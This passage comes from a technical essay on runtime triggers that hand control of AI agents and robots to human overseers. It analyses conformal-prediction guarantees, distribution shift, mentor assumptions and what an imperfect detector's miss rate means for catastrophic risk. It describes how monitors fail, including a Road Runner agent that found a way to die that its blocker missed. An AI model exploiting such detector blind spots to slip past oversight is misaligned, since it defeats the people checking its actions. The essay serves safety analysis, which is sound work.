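With 99 dangerous cases and *k* = 5, the trigger misses at most 5% of new dangerous cases. This limit holds even if the score is poor, but the trigger then fires on most safe steps too.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of cases that the designer might have collected. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that the scores are independent and come from one distribution, to get a guarantee for the particular set collected. For very low miss rates, this guarantee requires about three times as much data. If the threshold is the lowest of *N* scores, 9,999 dangerous cases give an average miss rate of 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that a particular threshold has a miss rate this low, the designer needs about 30,000 cases, as many as for a clean test. The numbers match because the probability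 that the threshold's miss rate exceeds *m* is again (1 − *m*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Robot failures are hard to collect, so some detectors use successful runs instead. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* calibrates its threshold on successful runs, so its guarantee limits how often the detector flags a run that would have succeeded. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the detector misses a failure, so even a detector that never flagged a run would satisfy it.

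Both kinds of guarantee depend on new cases resembling the old ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) requires the calibration and test runs to come from the same distribution. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calculates how much protection remains when they do not. Its method marks out a region of states that should contain a robot's errors, with a probability of at most ε that an error falls outside. If the distribution of errors changes, this probability can rise to

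$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon+\frac{N}{N+1}\left(2d-d^2\right)$$

where *d* is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of errors. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

| Difference *d* between old and new errors | Highest possible share of errors outside the region (ε = 5%, *N* = 99) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
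| 1 | 100% |

The guarantee holds when conditions change but the errors don't. If the robot starts further from the obstacles but still hits them in the same way, *d* stays close to 0. But if all the new errors are of kinds that never occurred before, as in a novel catastrophe, *d* is 1 and the guarantee disappears. The designer can't calculate *d* in advance, because that would require knowing the new errors.

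The agent's own learning can also break the guarantee. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, adjusting the safety margins changes how the controlled systems behave, which changes the distribution of future scores. The Road Runner agent caused this kind of shift when it stopped dying in the ways the blocker detected and found a new way to die that the blocker missed.

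*SAFECAST* (2026) addresses failure detection under this kind of shift for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It builds on a detector that predicts risk from the hidden states of the robot's policy network and compares it with a conformal threshold that varies over time. Like the feature-based triggers in CoinRun, such a detector can't recover information the policy network has discarded.

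### Where deep networks fall short of the assumptions

Cohen and Hutter require a list of world-models long enough to include the true one, which is too long for any computer. A practical agent might use five networks instead. With equal weights, any β of 0.8 or more includes all five, so raising β further can't make the agent more cautious. In the earlier example, the theorem required a β of 0.99999999999. An ensemble would need about 100 billion equally weighted members to make distinctions that fine.

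Having many models would not be enough, because the proof also needs one that predicts disaster after the unprecedented event. There is no reason to expect such a model among networks trained on the same safe data.

The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues requires accurate distances between states, though not a list of worlds. In the earlier one-dimensional example with a million steps, the learner made about 32 errors and the trigger kept their combined risk to about 0.03. Suppose the detector wrongly treats the state as familiar in a share *m* of these errors, and each of those errors could be fatal. The extra risk could then reach 32*m*, so *m* would have to be below about 1 in 1,000 to keep it under 0.03. At the 17% miss rate Anthropic measured in a very different setting, the detector would miss about five of the 32 errors.

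The LunarLander results suggest that detectors are far from this standard for some changes. Delayed observations are especially difficult because each one shows an ordinary state that is no longer current. The distance to past examples could be zero even though the mentor's old answer is now wrong. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent observes the whole state, and list this assumption among the limitations of their result.

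Both theories also assume a mentor who answers before the agent has to act. Saunders and colleagues rule out human intervention for inherently fast tasks, and warn that slowing down a task could make the agent learn too slowly. An unattended Claude Code session may wait hours for an answer. If the agent can pause safely, the wait only delays its work, but the CoinRun agent can't pause mid-jump.

The mentor must also act well. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor always takes the same action in a given state. Cohen and Hutter allow a mentor who acts partly at random or takes the whole history into account. Human overseers are probably less consistent than Plaut and colleagues assume, as the signs of approval fatigue in Anthropic's test suggest. Most of the reinforcement learning experiments used a program as the expert, so they don't show how well handover works with a tired human.

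### Why an imperfect trigger can still be worth having

A trigger can be useful without satisfying a theorem. The theorems must hold in every environment that fits their assumptions, even one where the mentor's policy consists of thousands of unrelated choices. An office robot works in a much more regular environment, and its designer can put a gate at the top of the stairs. Cohen and Hutter suggest that approximations of their agent might keep its good properties in practice, even where nobody can prove it.

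Many mistakes are also repairable. A delivery robot that would damage 100 parcels a year without help damages about 17 if the trigger misses 17% of the dangerous moments and the overseer prevents damage in the rest. Halving the miss rate halves the damage, so no particular rate separates safe from unsafe. Saunders and colleagues counted the Road Runner blocker as only a partial success because their goal was zero deaths, but a 50-fold reduction in repairable harm would be excellent.

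Catastrophes are different because the first one ends the run. If a trigger misses 17% of dangerous steps and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 17% for a single dangerous step, 84% for ten and practically 100% for a hundred. An imperfect trigger therefore removes most of the risk for an agent that will meet only one dangerous step in its lifetime, but for an agent that will meet hundreds, it mainly delays the catastrophe, until about the sixth dangerous step on average.

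The benefit also depends on how much more people use the agent once they have a trigger. With a miss rate of 17%, an operator who lets the agent take six times as many dangerous steps will see about as many accidents as before. Operators are likely to use the agent more, since saving human attention is one of the main reasons to install a trigger. A company that replaces constant supervision with a trigger should therefore compare the trigger's miss rate with that of its human supervisors, and account for the extra work the agent will do without them.
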